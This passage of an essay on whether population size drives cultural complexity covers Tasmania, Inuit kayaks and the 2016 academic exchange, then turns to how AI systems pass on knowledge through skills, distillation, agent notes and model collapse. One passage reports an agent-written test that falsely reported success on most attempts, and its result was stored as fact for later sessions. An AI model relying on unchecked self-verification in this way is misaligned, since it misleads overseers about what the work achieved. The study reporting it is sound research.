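They conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but were not outliers. The table still partly supports Henrich, because the Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt are islanders too, and the two mainland peoples had the most tools. But both mainland peoples lived in the dry interior, where food is less dependable, so the table also fits the theory that people make more elaborate tools when food may run short. Henrich also cites a comparison by the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, in which the Tasmanians had by far the simplest food-getting technology of 13 foraging peoples.

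According to Collard and colleagues, bone points are the only tools that Tasmanians definitely stopped making after the island was cut off. Making one takes little skill, since it only involves breaking a long bone and grinding the end on something rough. Yet at European contact Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. A population large enough to keep building canoes was also large enough to keep making bone points.

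Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts that women had to pull along while swimming, but Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) call them seaworthy in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Rex Greeno, a Tasmanian Aboriginal canoe-builder, built a 4.7-metre replica from early historical descriptions, and Collard and colleagues use a photograph of it to show how complex the construction was.

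People probably used some of the bone points to make warm clothing, so the argument about the points is convincing only if making them was the whole craft. Henrich and colleagues reply that the tool has to be judged together with the things it was used to make. Grinding a point is easy, but making a fitted fur garment is not. People in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre into exposed skin. The missing points don't show whether Tasmanians lost the skill of making fitted clothes or stopped needing them.

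The evidence that Tasmanians stopped fishing is weaker. Rhys Jones found many fish bones in deposits between 8,000 and 5,000 years old and none after about 3,800 years ago. He estimated that fish had once supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. Bassett argued in 2004 that the bones were the right sizes and species to have come from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich points out that this doesn't explain why seal bones continue in the deposits after fish bones stop. Taylor found historical records which suggest that some Tasmanians ate fish at the time of European contact, although other accounts describe them refusing it with disgust.

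Henrich thinks his case survives even if Tasmanians never fished, since their failure to take it up would be just as puzzling. Collard and colleagues disagree because Tasmanians had plenty of shellfish and seals, so fishing may not have been worth the effort. Britain's first farmers also ate no seafood, even where they lived near the coast, and their population grew rapidly, so an absence of fishing is poor evidence of a lost skill.

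Other archaeologists have explained the changes as sensible choices. Vanderwal, for instance, suggested in 1978 that grease and ochre protected people from the weather better than clothing did. Henrich answers explanations based on the cold, wet climate with the example of Tierra del Fuego, ten degrees further south. People there also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, nets, bird snares, barbed spears, moccasins and sewn canoes. He attributes the difference to a population that was at least twice as large and in contact with its northern neighbours. The comparison shows that a cold coast does not by itself lead people to give up complex tools, but it does not single out population as the cause, because Tierra del Fuego is also harsher, and harsher places may call for more tools.

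Between about 950 and 700 years ago, people on the central coast of California switched from fishing with nets to using hooks and lines, which catch less food per hour. To work out whether the fishers had lost a skill or chosen to change, the archaeologists Brian Codding and Terry Jones reasoned that people losing a skill would slowly return to an older technique, while people responding to new conditions would quickly adopt a new one. The change was quick and the hooks were of a new kind, so Codding and Jones concluded that net-fishing, which takes a team, was no longer worth the effort.

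By that test, Tasmania looks more like a loss. Bone tools dwindled over thousands of years, and nobody has identified a new tool that replaced them. But a slow change in climate could also produce a slow change in tools, so the test is only suggestive. The philosopher Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, treats Henrich's model as an alternative to other accounts of how the tools could have disappeared. That seems fair, because the model gives a possible cause, but the Tasmanian evidence is too thin to show that it was the actual one.

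### Skills that people lost and recovered

Some losses are much better documented. Weavers in Tonga once used a technique that impressed Captain Cook's expedition, but they lost it after European contact. The cause of the loss is unclear, since contact changed much more than the number of weavers. Weavers have begun to reconstruct the technique from a tattered specimen found later in a museum collection. Their work shows that an object can preserve some knowledge after everyone who had that knowledge has died, provided that skilled people can work out from the object how to make another.

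Bell (2015) studied Tongan women learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their skill levels followed the lopsided Gumbel distribution that Henrich had assumed, and Bell used the results to estimate the typical copying loss and the spread between learners. He concluded that skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. This is rare direct evidence on quantities that modellers usually assume, though it comes from a single craft.

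The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost the kayak in the nineteenth century, apparently after an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to build one. They went without kayaks for decades, until Inuit migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them in the 1860s, which shows how much contact matters. The loss resembles Enquist and colleagues' model of small populations, in which the people who hold a trait are lost suddenly, more than the gradual decline in Henrich's model.

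Dwight Read draws the opposite conclusion from the same people in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012). He notes that the Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik Inuit of east Greenland both had complex implements, although each group could learn from only a few hundred people. He calls this a direct contradiction of Henrich's model. That contradiction isn't established, because nobody has measured how many learners a harpoon or a sledge requires, and a few hundred may be enough. The Inuit cases do show that small populations can keep some very complex tools for a long time.

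### Population and the Upper Palaeolithic

Powell and colleagues tested their version of Henrich's model on art, ornaments and more elaborate tools, which appeared at different times in different parts of the world. They used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density that Europe had when its Upper Palaeolithic began. If density was the cause, the new objects should appear in each region at about that time.

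They found a match in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. The new objects also became scarce in sub-Saharan Africa between 75,000 and 40,000 years ago, although population density there had not fallen below the threshold. Collard and colleagues add that later estimates, from whole genomes, produce different mismatches. In these estimates, Africa's population was shrinking when the objects first appeared there, and Europe's was at a historic low.

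Shellfish sizes also provide evidence of past population size, without relying on genetics. Where more people gather shellfish, the shellfish tend to be smaller, because fewer live long enough to grow large. In South Africa, shellfish did not shrink until the Later Stone Age, so a rise in population is unlikely to explain the complex objects that people made there before then.

The model requires the number of people who could learn a craft from one another, and none of these measures provides it. Genetic estimates reflect who had children with whom over long periods, and shellfish reflect how many people ate from one stretch of coast. This also makes Powell and colleagues' partial match weak support for the model.

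### Comparing many societies

Comparisons across living or historically recorded societies avoid some of these dating problems. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd chose islands, where it is easier to say who belongs to a population. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), they compared the marine foraging tools of ten societies around the time of early European contact. They counted each society's tools and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying shellfish off a reef scored 1, and a baited crab trap with a lever scored 16.

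Kline and Boyd compared ten island societies and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more parts per tool. This held after they controlled for the risk of food shortage and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each society. But the sample is small, and causation could run the other way, since better fishing gear can feed more people.

A larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found a similar result in 40 farming and herding societies. Larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, again after allowing for the risk of food shortage. This result deserves some weight because Mark Collard is a leading critic of the population explanation.

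Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found otherwise. The table lists the eight studies that Collard and colleagues accept as adequate tests because each compared population size with at least one other possible cause.

| Sample | What best explained the technology |
|---|---|
| 10 fishing and farming societies in Oceania | population size |
| 40 farming and herding societies | population size |
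| 20 hunter-gatherer societies worldwide | risk of food shortage |
| The same 20, with additional measures | risk, and how much people moved |
| 49 hunter-gatherer societies worldwide | risk of food shortage |
| 85 societies in western North America | environmental risk |
| Types of projectile point in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | global temperature |
| Fishing gear in central California, about 950 to 700 years ago | changed returns from fishing |

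According to the risk explanation, which comes from the archaeologist Robin Torrence, people can use general-purpose tools when a failed hunt matters little. When failure could mean starvation, they make specialised tools, which tend to have more parts. For example, a hunter who meets a seal once a week needs a harpoon that will not let it escape.

In the second study of the 20 societies, Read found that risk usually had the strongest influence, that mobility also mattered and that population size did not. His later paper concludes that the effect of risk depends on how often people move each year. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) takes the same position and argues that people add parts to a tool to make it work better. It accepts that population size and complexity can be related under some conditions, but not through the process in Henrich's model.

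Risk doesn't explain everything either. Vaesen and colleagues acknowledge that some studies, including the one on farmers and herders, did not support the risk explanation, and they think there are probably several causes.

### The 2016 exchange

The dispute peaked in April 2016, when Vaesen and colleagues published a critique of the models of Henrich and of Powell and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They combined the mathematical objections about how learners choose teachers with the evidence on Tasmania, the Upper Palaeolithic and the eight comparisons.

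They also questioned why lower skill would lead people to use simpler tools. Suppose an epidemic leaves a village with worse net-makers, so that its nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. The villagers could switch to hand lines, as the model requires, but with fewer people to feed, they might accept the smaller catch. They might also practise more, store food, trade or hunt something else.

In November, Henrich and eight co-signers replied in a letter. They answered the example of the nets by arguing that technology often fails all at once. People who forget how to make a bowstring have no working bow, rather than one that is 10% worse, and their knowledge of arrow shafts and feathers becomes useless too. Both arguments are plausible for some tools, so whether a fall in skill leads to the loss of a tool probably depends on how much the tool's parts rely on one another.

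The sides also disagreed about who teaches whom. Vaesen and colleagues cited studies in which foragers said they had learned most crafts from their parents. If people learned only from parents, a larger population would not help. Henrich and colleagues replied that people tend to name their first teacher and leave out later ones. The anthropologist Robert Aunger compared the food taboos of adults in central Africa with those of their parents and found that the adults had changed their taboos after about age 20. Aka foragers had also recently adopted the crossbow, which they could not have learned from their parents because their parents never had one.

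The most important point in the reply was that the hunter-gatherer studies used census figures for local groups, while the model is about the pool of learners. One sample included nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, formed alliances and held ceremonies together. In northern California, several of the groups in the sample used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare using such groups to testing the theory by counting the tools in different American cities.

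They also doubted the census figures. Nearly all the studies that found no effect took their figures from the same book by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. The appendix compares his numbers for 15 Californian groups with those of Martin Baumhoff, who had selected only groups with reliable counts. The table shows six of these groups.

| Group | Binford | Baumhoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tolowa | 2,562 | 2,400 |
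| Yurok | 2,500 | 3,100 |
| Northern Pomo | 3,360 | 7,010 |
| Wappo | 1,170 | 4,600 |
| North Foothills Yokuts | 360 | 3,900 |
| Mono Lake Paiute | 170 | 7,032 |

The two sources give the same population for only one of the 15 groups. They also rank the groups differently by size, with a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This rises to 0.65 without the Mono Lake Paiute, whose population a third source puts at 3,640. Errors this large could easily hide a real effect of population size, so the absence of a correlation in these studies is weak evidence that there is no effect.

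Henrich and colleagues added that the critics had counted overlapping samples as separate tests, and that the Californian fishing study was not a statistical test. They also listed supporting evidence that the critique had left out. In Polynesia, for example, larger populations gain new words faster and smaller ones lose words faster. Larger cities produce more patents, although they also have more specialists and attract inventors from elsewhere.

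Vaesen and colleagues published a rejoinder alongside the letter. Collard and colleagues' review, published in June, had already given two answers to an earlier version of the census objection. One is that most of the hunter-gatherer figures were obtained in the same way as the figures for farmers, which do show an effect. Henrich and colleagues dispute this, saying that the sample of farmers and herders consists largely of distinct peoples with their own languages and territories, and that some of these peoples number in the millions.

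The second answer is that hunter-gatherers have more complex tools where the environment is less productive. Better population figures would support the theory only if they showed larger populations in poorer environments, but hunter-gatherers live more densely in richer ones. This is a serious problem for the view that population size alone determines complexity. It is less serious if risk also matters, as Henrich and colleagues believe, because a strong effect of risk could outweigh an effect of population. People in poor environments may also travel further and so meet more potential teachers, even though they live more sparsely.

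In a sample of 49 hunter-gatherer societies, larger populations had more complex tools on some measures, but the relationship disappeared once researchers controlled for risk and mobility. If mobility increases the number of people a learner can meet, controlling for it may remove part of the effect the study was meant to detect.

Settling whether population size affects cultural complexity would require measuring the pool of learners for each craft, which none of the hunter-gatherer studies did. Effective population size, which in genetics describes how strongly chance affects a population, is not a substitute. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) finds that it can fall well below the census figure when many people learn from one person. Henrich expects large numbers to help most in that same situation, when everyone can find and copy the best teacher. *Modelling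 effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) still describes the hypothesis as highly debated and cites findings on both sides.

The exchange also did not settle the debate over Tasmania. Henrich and colleagues left it for a separate paper, arguing that little in the theory depends on one example. That is true, but it leaves the critics' arguments about bone points and canoes without a detailed reply.

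The role of specialists is also unresolved. Larger societies usually have more of them, and a full-time blacksmith can master techniques that someone who must also farm and build cannot. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the studies with positive results controlled for this, so the correlation may reflect practice time rather than the number of learners. Henrich and colleagues reply that specialisation results from accumulated knowledge, because people divide up what has become too much for one person to learn. If so, controlling for specialisation would hide some of the effect of population. Specialisation also reduces the number of people who know each craft. According to *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023), dividing a population into guilds might let it hold more knowledge overall but make that knowledge easier to lose.

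## Which AI knowledge copies exactly and which does not

Most of the models above assume that learning sometimes fails, because people cannot copy one another's brains. Computers can copy a file bit for bit, check the copy, and redo it if it contains errors. For anything in a file, *p* in Enquist and colleagues' model is therefore practically 1, and a single cultural parent is enough to maintain a trait.

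Much of the knowledge in AI systems is in files, which can be copied exactly. A language model, which learns from text and produces text, has its knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, also leave code and notes for later agents. But some knowledge has to be passed on in other ways, and parts of it can be lost.

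| Knowledge | How it passes on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Copying the file | Nothing, if the recipient can run the same model |
| Code, stored notes and machine-checked proofs | Copying the file | The recipient may be unable to use it |
| A skill needed by a differently designed model | Training on the first model's outputs | The outputs may not cover the whole skill |
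| An agent's findings | Writing a summary | The writer may leave out something that matters later |
| Knowledge needed by the next version of a model | Training again, partly on model-generated text | Rare knowledge may disappear |

### One file, several readers

In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had language models write skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of task, and gave identical copies to other models. The table shows the percentage of spreadsheet tasks that three of the models solved.

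| Model using the skills | No skills | Skills by Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills by Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills by Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

The smallest model's skills helped that model but badly hurt Gemini's performance. They included workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line. These workarounds kept Gemini from writing complete programs and made it use up its limited steps on repeated checks. The small model's mathematics skills, however, raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%.

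*SkillRevise* (2026) reports a similar test on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved with skills it had written. Four other models solved 6 to 16 of the tasks without skills, 11 to 33 with exact copies of GPT-5.5's skills, and 26 to 41 with skills revised for each model. A recipient can also do better than the model that wrote the skills. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), a small Qwen model solved 98.5% of a set of household tasks with skills from GPT-4o, which solved 96.3%.

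All these copies are perfect as text, but as ways of passing on an ability they range from excellent to harmful. Charbonneau's point that fidelity depends on which differences count therefore applies to machines too.

### Training a student on a teacher's outputs

Weights fit only the model design they came from, so moving a skill into a different design requires training. In the usual method, distillation, a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes. The student's weights change until its outputs resemble the teacher's. But the training data cover only a limited number of cases, and in other cases the student's outputs may differ from the teacher's.

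Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, measured something close to this with simulated robot arms. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to control the arms, recorded their runs, and used the recordings to train a neural network that turns camera images into movements. The network did worse than the program on 126 of 305 tasks, equally well on 164 and better on 15.

The number of demonstrations seems to have mattered a great deal. In the hardest group of tasks, the network succeeded 20.8% of the time on tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94.0% of the time on those with 300 or more. Some of this difference is probably due to task difficulty, since a program that often fails at a task produces few successful demonstrations of it.

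When the experimenters moved the camera, the network did better than the programs it learned from. It still succeeded 69% of the time, while the programs' success rate fell to 9% because they relied on a fixed camera position. These figures may not apply to distillation between language models, since the teacher here was a program.

### Retelling a text

Agents also pass on knowledge by restating it, and any change they make becomes the next agent's starting point. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 retellings with six language models. Toxic language almost disappeared, while texts grew shorter with some models and longer with others. Perez and colleagues interpret these trends as movement toward attractors, end points that retellings approach from many starting texts. Attraction was weakest when the models rephrased a text and strongest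 when they continued it.

Their experiment measured tone, difficulty and length, but not factual accuracy. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by having small models translate texts into other languages and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a report that a lorry driver was fined for dropping a load of slabs became a story about a car that received compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. In the worst chains, which used four other languages, the original text supported only 5.4% of the statements in the retranslated version after ten rounds. Randomness in the output caused much of the drift. When the researchers removed nearly all of this randomness in a chain through French, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

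Stronger models with instructions to preserve the facts do much better. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, sent briefs with twelve invented facts through six agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's message. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, and all of them when instructed to convey every fact and leave names and numbers unchanged. A small model kept 61% to 82%.

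Zeng also put a wrong name into some of the small model's messages halfway along the chain. The error was still there at the end in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The agents could not correct it because nothing else in the message indicated the right name.

### Summaries of unfinished work

Zeng's agents received facts that somebody already knew. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) found that a discovery is harder to pass on while it is unfinished. Liu used 56 small text games whose rules the players had to work out. In each chain, eight agents played one life each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. For comparison, other agents inherited nothing, and single agents played all eight lives and kept their whole history. The table shows average scores out of 5, taken from the last four lives for the chains and the single agents.

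| Model | No inheritance | Chain with notes | One agent with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 |

All the chains did much better than agents without inheritance, so knowledge accumulated. But they learned more slowly than the single agents. The eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent had after 2.5 to 4.1 lives, depending on the model.

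Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous summary, rather than from the 300-character limit, which left enough room to state all the rules of any game. On the ten games where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, its chains scored 1.65 with ordinary notes and 3.47 when the writer of each note could also read the complete record of earlier lives. When each new agent received that record instead of a note, the chains scored 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24. Some rules show up only when an agent compares several lives, and an agent that doesn't yet know which observations matter leaves them out of its note.

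The notes behaved much like traits with one cultural parent. For gpt-6.1-sol, a correct fact was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. At these rates, gains and losses should balance when the notes contain about 56% of the facts (0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11)). The actual share rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth and stayed there.

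In *Language and Experience* (2025), agents passed messages through ten generations in each of ten games. Scores rose in every game that the first generation had not already mastered. But in two games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones, partly because a message about one strategy could steer successors away from a better one.

### Generations that inherit files

Agents can avoid much of this loss by leaving complete files. *TerraLingua* (2026) notes that the weights of such agents usually stay fixed, so any long-term change has to be stored in lasting artifacts.

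*AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of inheritance on 16 past competitions where people wrote programs to make predictions from tables of data. Most new agents started with a copy of a successful predecessor's code, notes and records of experiments. The agents' programs beat an average of 71.13% of the human teams. When every agent started from scratch, they beat 65.76% under the same stopping rule and 67.25% with the full budget. A single agent with the same allowance of attempts beat 61.20%.

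Inheritance therefore seems to have added about four or five percentage points, though Tan and colleagues caution that their results do not isolate its causal effect. Many agents did better than one even without inheritance, so fresh starts alone account for part of the advantage.

Wang and colleagues had agents keep a library of code and notes as they moved from one robot task to the next. Where a model already succeeded 30 to 80% of the time, the library raised the success rate by an average of 12.0 percentage points over starting each task from nothing with the same amount of time. It added only 0.9 points when the success rate was above that range, which left little to gain, and 3.0 points when the rate was below it, where models rarely reused what they had saved.

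The content of the library also mattered. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with Opus's. In another part of the study, an Opus agent wrote a faulty test for whether an object was in the right place. The test reported success on 699 attempts and was wrong on 91% of them. The agent saved the test's result as a fact, and every later session inherited it. That run succeeded on 4.6% of its attempts, while two runs with the same setup but without the faulty test succeeded on 15.5% and 23.6%.

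A record of failures can help an agent improve a model's skills. Tang and colleagues kept permanent notes on recurring errors and rejected changes to the skills. Gemini averaged 63.7% on four kinds of task when the agent revising its skills could read these notes, compared with 48.7% without them.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed them on, including to weaker models that could not have invented them alone. This nearly meets the definition of cumulative culture, but the stronger models invented the languages without any earlier ones to build on. *GlossoGen* claims only that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture.

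### Training on model-generated data

An old model's file stays unchanged, but its knowledge reaches the next version only through training. More and more of the available training text comes from other models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that careless use of such text can cause model collapse. According to the summary of their finding in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappear from the data and the model's behaviour becomes much narrower. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that the same process can occur when developers repeatedly fine-tune (further train) an existing model on generated data.

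Rare knowledge is most at risk because a limited sample can miss it. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts a model generates contains a certain fact. If the next model trains on 1,000 of these texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case it is lost. Small populations in Enquist and colleagues' model lose traits by chance in the same way.

When models train on earlier models' output, keeping the old data preserves much more of the original variation. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to 100 real measurements and generates 100 new ones, the next model fits a curve to those, and so on. With the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance, which measures how spread out the values are, shrinks by 1% with each model. After 100 models it is down to 37% of the original, and extreme values have become very rare. If each model also trains on all the earlier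 data, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies this kind of accumulation, also with bell curves. It concludes that models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data in the training set shrinks toward zero and training treats real and generated data alike.

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to realistic models. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. It also cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* mentions a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further. It also mentions critics who consider many of the catastrophic scenarios unrealistic.

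Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model that is still useful can count as collapsed.

Another remedy is to check generated data before using them. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes methods in which a second model scores the data and rejects poor examples, or expert rules correct them. Like the learners in Henrich's model, these methods depend on telling good results from bad ones. This is easiest when a computer can check the results, as with formal proofs.

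### The classification of finite simple groups

Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

Any library could copy those pages, but readers also needed knowledge that was not in them. The Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) explains that authors used different definitions and left out steps that they expected specialists to supply. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat the project as a collaboration across generations in which trust and consensus played a part. The few people who understood how the whole proof fitted together were growing old. In terms of the models, the knowledge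 was more likely to be lost because it had few holders and was hard to learn.

Mathematicians had been trying to reduce this risk. Scientific American describes a 350-page overview by Michael Aschbacher, Richard Lyons, Stephen Smith and Ronald Solomon. In 2015, Thomas reported in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* that a group was partway through rewriting the full proof.

In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete version of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. For comparison, 韩 reports that 15 people took six years to produce a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification.

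The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 deviations from the published record were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, a 1986 proof relied on a false claim. Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon to close the gap with a new theorem, which built on a theory Solomon had published in 1976. Every copy of the 1986 proof had preserved the error for forty years, and two of the experts whose knowledge was at risk helped to repair it.

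Cureton, Ilin and colleagues link to the public code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so anyone can copy it and run the check again. As long as someone also keeps a working version of Lean, the proof no longer depends on anybody's memory. Understanding the proof still does, because a mathematician who wants to use its methods on a new problem has to learn them, and they are hard to learn from 43.1 million lines of code.

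### Secrecy, ownership and deletion

Exact copying also requires access to the model's weights. Some developers publish them, as with the Qwen models that Tang and colleagues ran themselves, but others keep them secret. Users of a closed model such as Gemini can copy its abilities only imperfectly, by training another model on its outputs, and the owner's terms may forbid this. Zeng points out that when agents from different companies work together, text messages are the only channel that a system's designer controls.

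Secrecy also affects research. Liu's code is not public, so other researchers would have to rebuild the games from their description. Wang and colleagues could test one model with an inherited library on only 58 of the 105 hardest tasks, because the provider retired the model during the experiment. A provider can retire a model without deleting its weights, but users who depend on the provider still lose access to the model.

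Ownership can also leave knowledge with very few independent holders. A craft that a thousand people know usually survives when some of them die, but a company with the only copies of a model's weights can delete them all at once, even if a thousand copies are running on its servers.

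## Where the limits lie when copying is exact

Exact copying would remove most of the thresholds and ceilings in the models above. Copying alone would still not add knowledge, because it only keeps what someone has already found. The table shows what remains of each model when learners lose nothing and copying takes no effort.

| Quantity | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a trait, one cultural parent | *p* = 1 | *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ |
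| The same, with *n* different parents | *p* = 1 | *x*ₜ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − *x*ₜ)ⁿ |
| Average skill in Henrich's model | α = 0 | Δ = β(0.577 + ln *N*) |
| Complexity of one trait in Andersson's model | *q* = 1 | no ceiling |
| Number of traits in Lewis and Laland's simulation, once the seeds run out | *r*₄ = 0 | growth of *r*₂ + *r*₃ per event |
| Stock of traits when culture makes people more creative | no loss | *K*ₜ₊₁ = *K*ₜ + *a* + *cK*ₜ |
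| Traits per person in Mesoudi's model | *c*ₛ = 0 | no ceiling |

With exact copying, one cultural parent per learner is enough to maintain a trait but not to spread it, and chance can still eliminate it. If 100 people each copy one randomly chosen adult perfectly, a new trait has a 1% chance of reaching everybody and a 99% chance of disappearing, because most learners never pick someone who has it. Even with two randomly chosen parents per learner, about 20% of new traits die out early. Exact copying prevents failed attempts, but learners still have to find somebody who knows the trait, which a searchable library of files makes much easier.

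With exact copying, Henrich's model has no critical population size, since even a lone learner gains 0.577β on average. Multiplying the number of learners by ten adds only 2.3β per generation, so going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 raises the gain from 7.5β to 9.8β.

Exact copying means setting both α and β to zero, because learners' results still vary when only α is zero. Any improvement then has to come from learners who experiment after they have copied. According to Henrich, people could never copy exactly, even with perfect powers of inference, because they see only what the expert does and have to reconstruct the skill behind it. Copying an AI model's weights does not require this reconstruction.

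Once no new seed traits remain in Lewis and Laland's simulation, the number of traits can grow only through combination and modification of existing ones. But if no traits are lost, the bad ones remain, so learners need a way to ignore them.

Copying a trained model also avoids most of the acquisition time that sets Mesoudi's ceiling. The time it takes depends on the size of the file, not on how long the training took. If learners in his main example inherited every trait instantly, each could use all their time for 100 attempts at new traits, about half of which would succeed. The tenth generation would then inherit 450 traits instead of 185, and the hundredth 4,950 instead of about 198. The number of traits would grow linearly because each attempt would still take time.

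### Where removing losses matters most

If a field has a 10% chance each year of gaining a step and a 9% chance of losing one, it gains a hundredth of a step per year on average, so 100 steps take about 10,000 years. Without the losses, they would take about 1,000 years.

| Yearly chance of a slip | Years to gain 100 steps | Speed-up from removing slips |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 5% | 2,000 | 2 times |
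| 1% | 1,110 | 1.1 times |
| 0% | 1,000 | none |

Exact copying therefore matters most where losses nearly cancel gains. Where copying errors are more likely than gains, it turns decline into progress. It adds very little in a field that already keeps almost everything.

Few modern fields have anything close to measured rates of gain and loss, but the handover of unfinished work between AI agents does. In Liu's chains of game-playing agents, the facts lost from the notes soon offset the facts that agents added. Replacing the notes with complete records more than doubled scores on the games where the chains had lost the most.

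Exact copying would probably also help preserve knowledge that few people hold and seldom practise, such as the classification of finite simple groups before the computer-checked proof. The same is probably true in workplaces where staff change often and write little down. Exact copying adds little for published mathematics and widely used software, which libraries and servers already preserve. It also adds little for most research inside an AI company, where code, results and weights have always been stored in files. If that research speeds up, exact copying alone is unlikely to be the cause.

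### Steps that wait for one another

Suppose a field has to take *D* steps, each of which depends on the one before. Finding a step takes *s* worker-years of search, which *N* workers can share. Testing it then takes *T* years, however many people work on it. The total time is

*D*(*T* + *s*/*N*)

which cannot fall below *DT*. The table gives the number of years when *s* is 10.

| Workers | 100 steps, half-year tests | 100 steps, quarter-year tests | 50 steps, half-year tests |
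|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 1,025 | 525 |
| 10 | 150 | 125 | 75 |
| 100 | 60 | 35 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 26 | 25.5 |
| No limit | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The first ten workers save 900 years, while going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves only nine. From then on, tests take up almost all of the time. The formula also overstates the benefit of large teams, because it assumes that workers can divide the search perfectly.

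Different things set *T* in different fields. A plant breeder waits for the crop to grow, and a medical researcher waits to see what happens to patients. AI researchers mostly wait for computers. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers with AI help can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but still need cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether the idea works. In other fields, the slowest part may be people checking the result.

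AI can shorten some of these tests. A computer can check a formal proof far faster than referees can read one, and a good simulation can replace part of an experiment. Forecasts can also save time, which is why *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends pretraining loss as a research tool. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

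However, shorter tests may give the wrong answer, because some changes to AI models bring large gains only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale might drop it.

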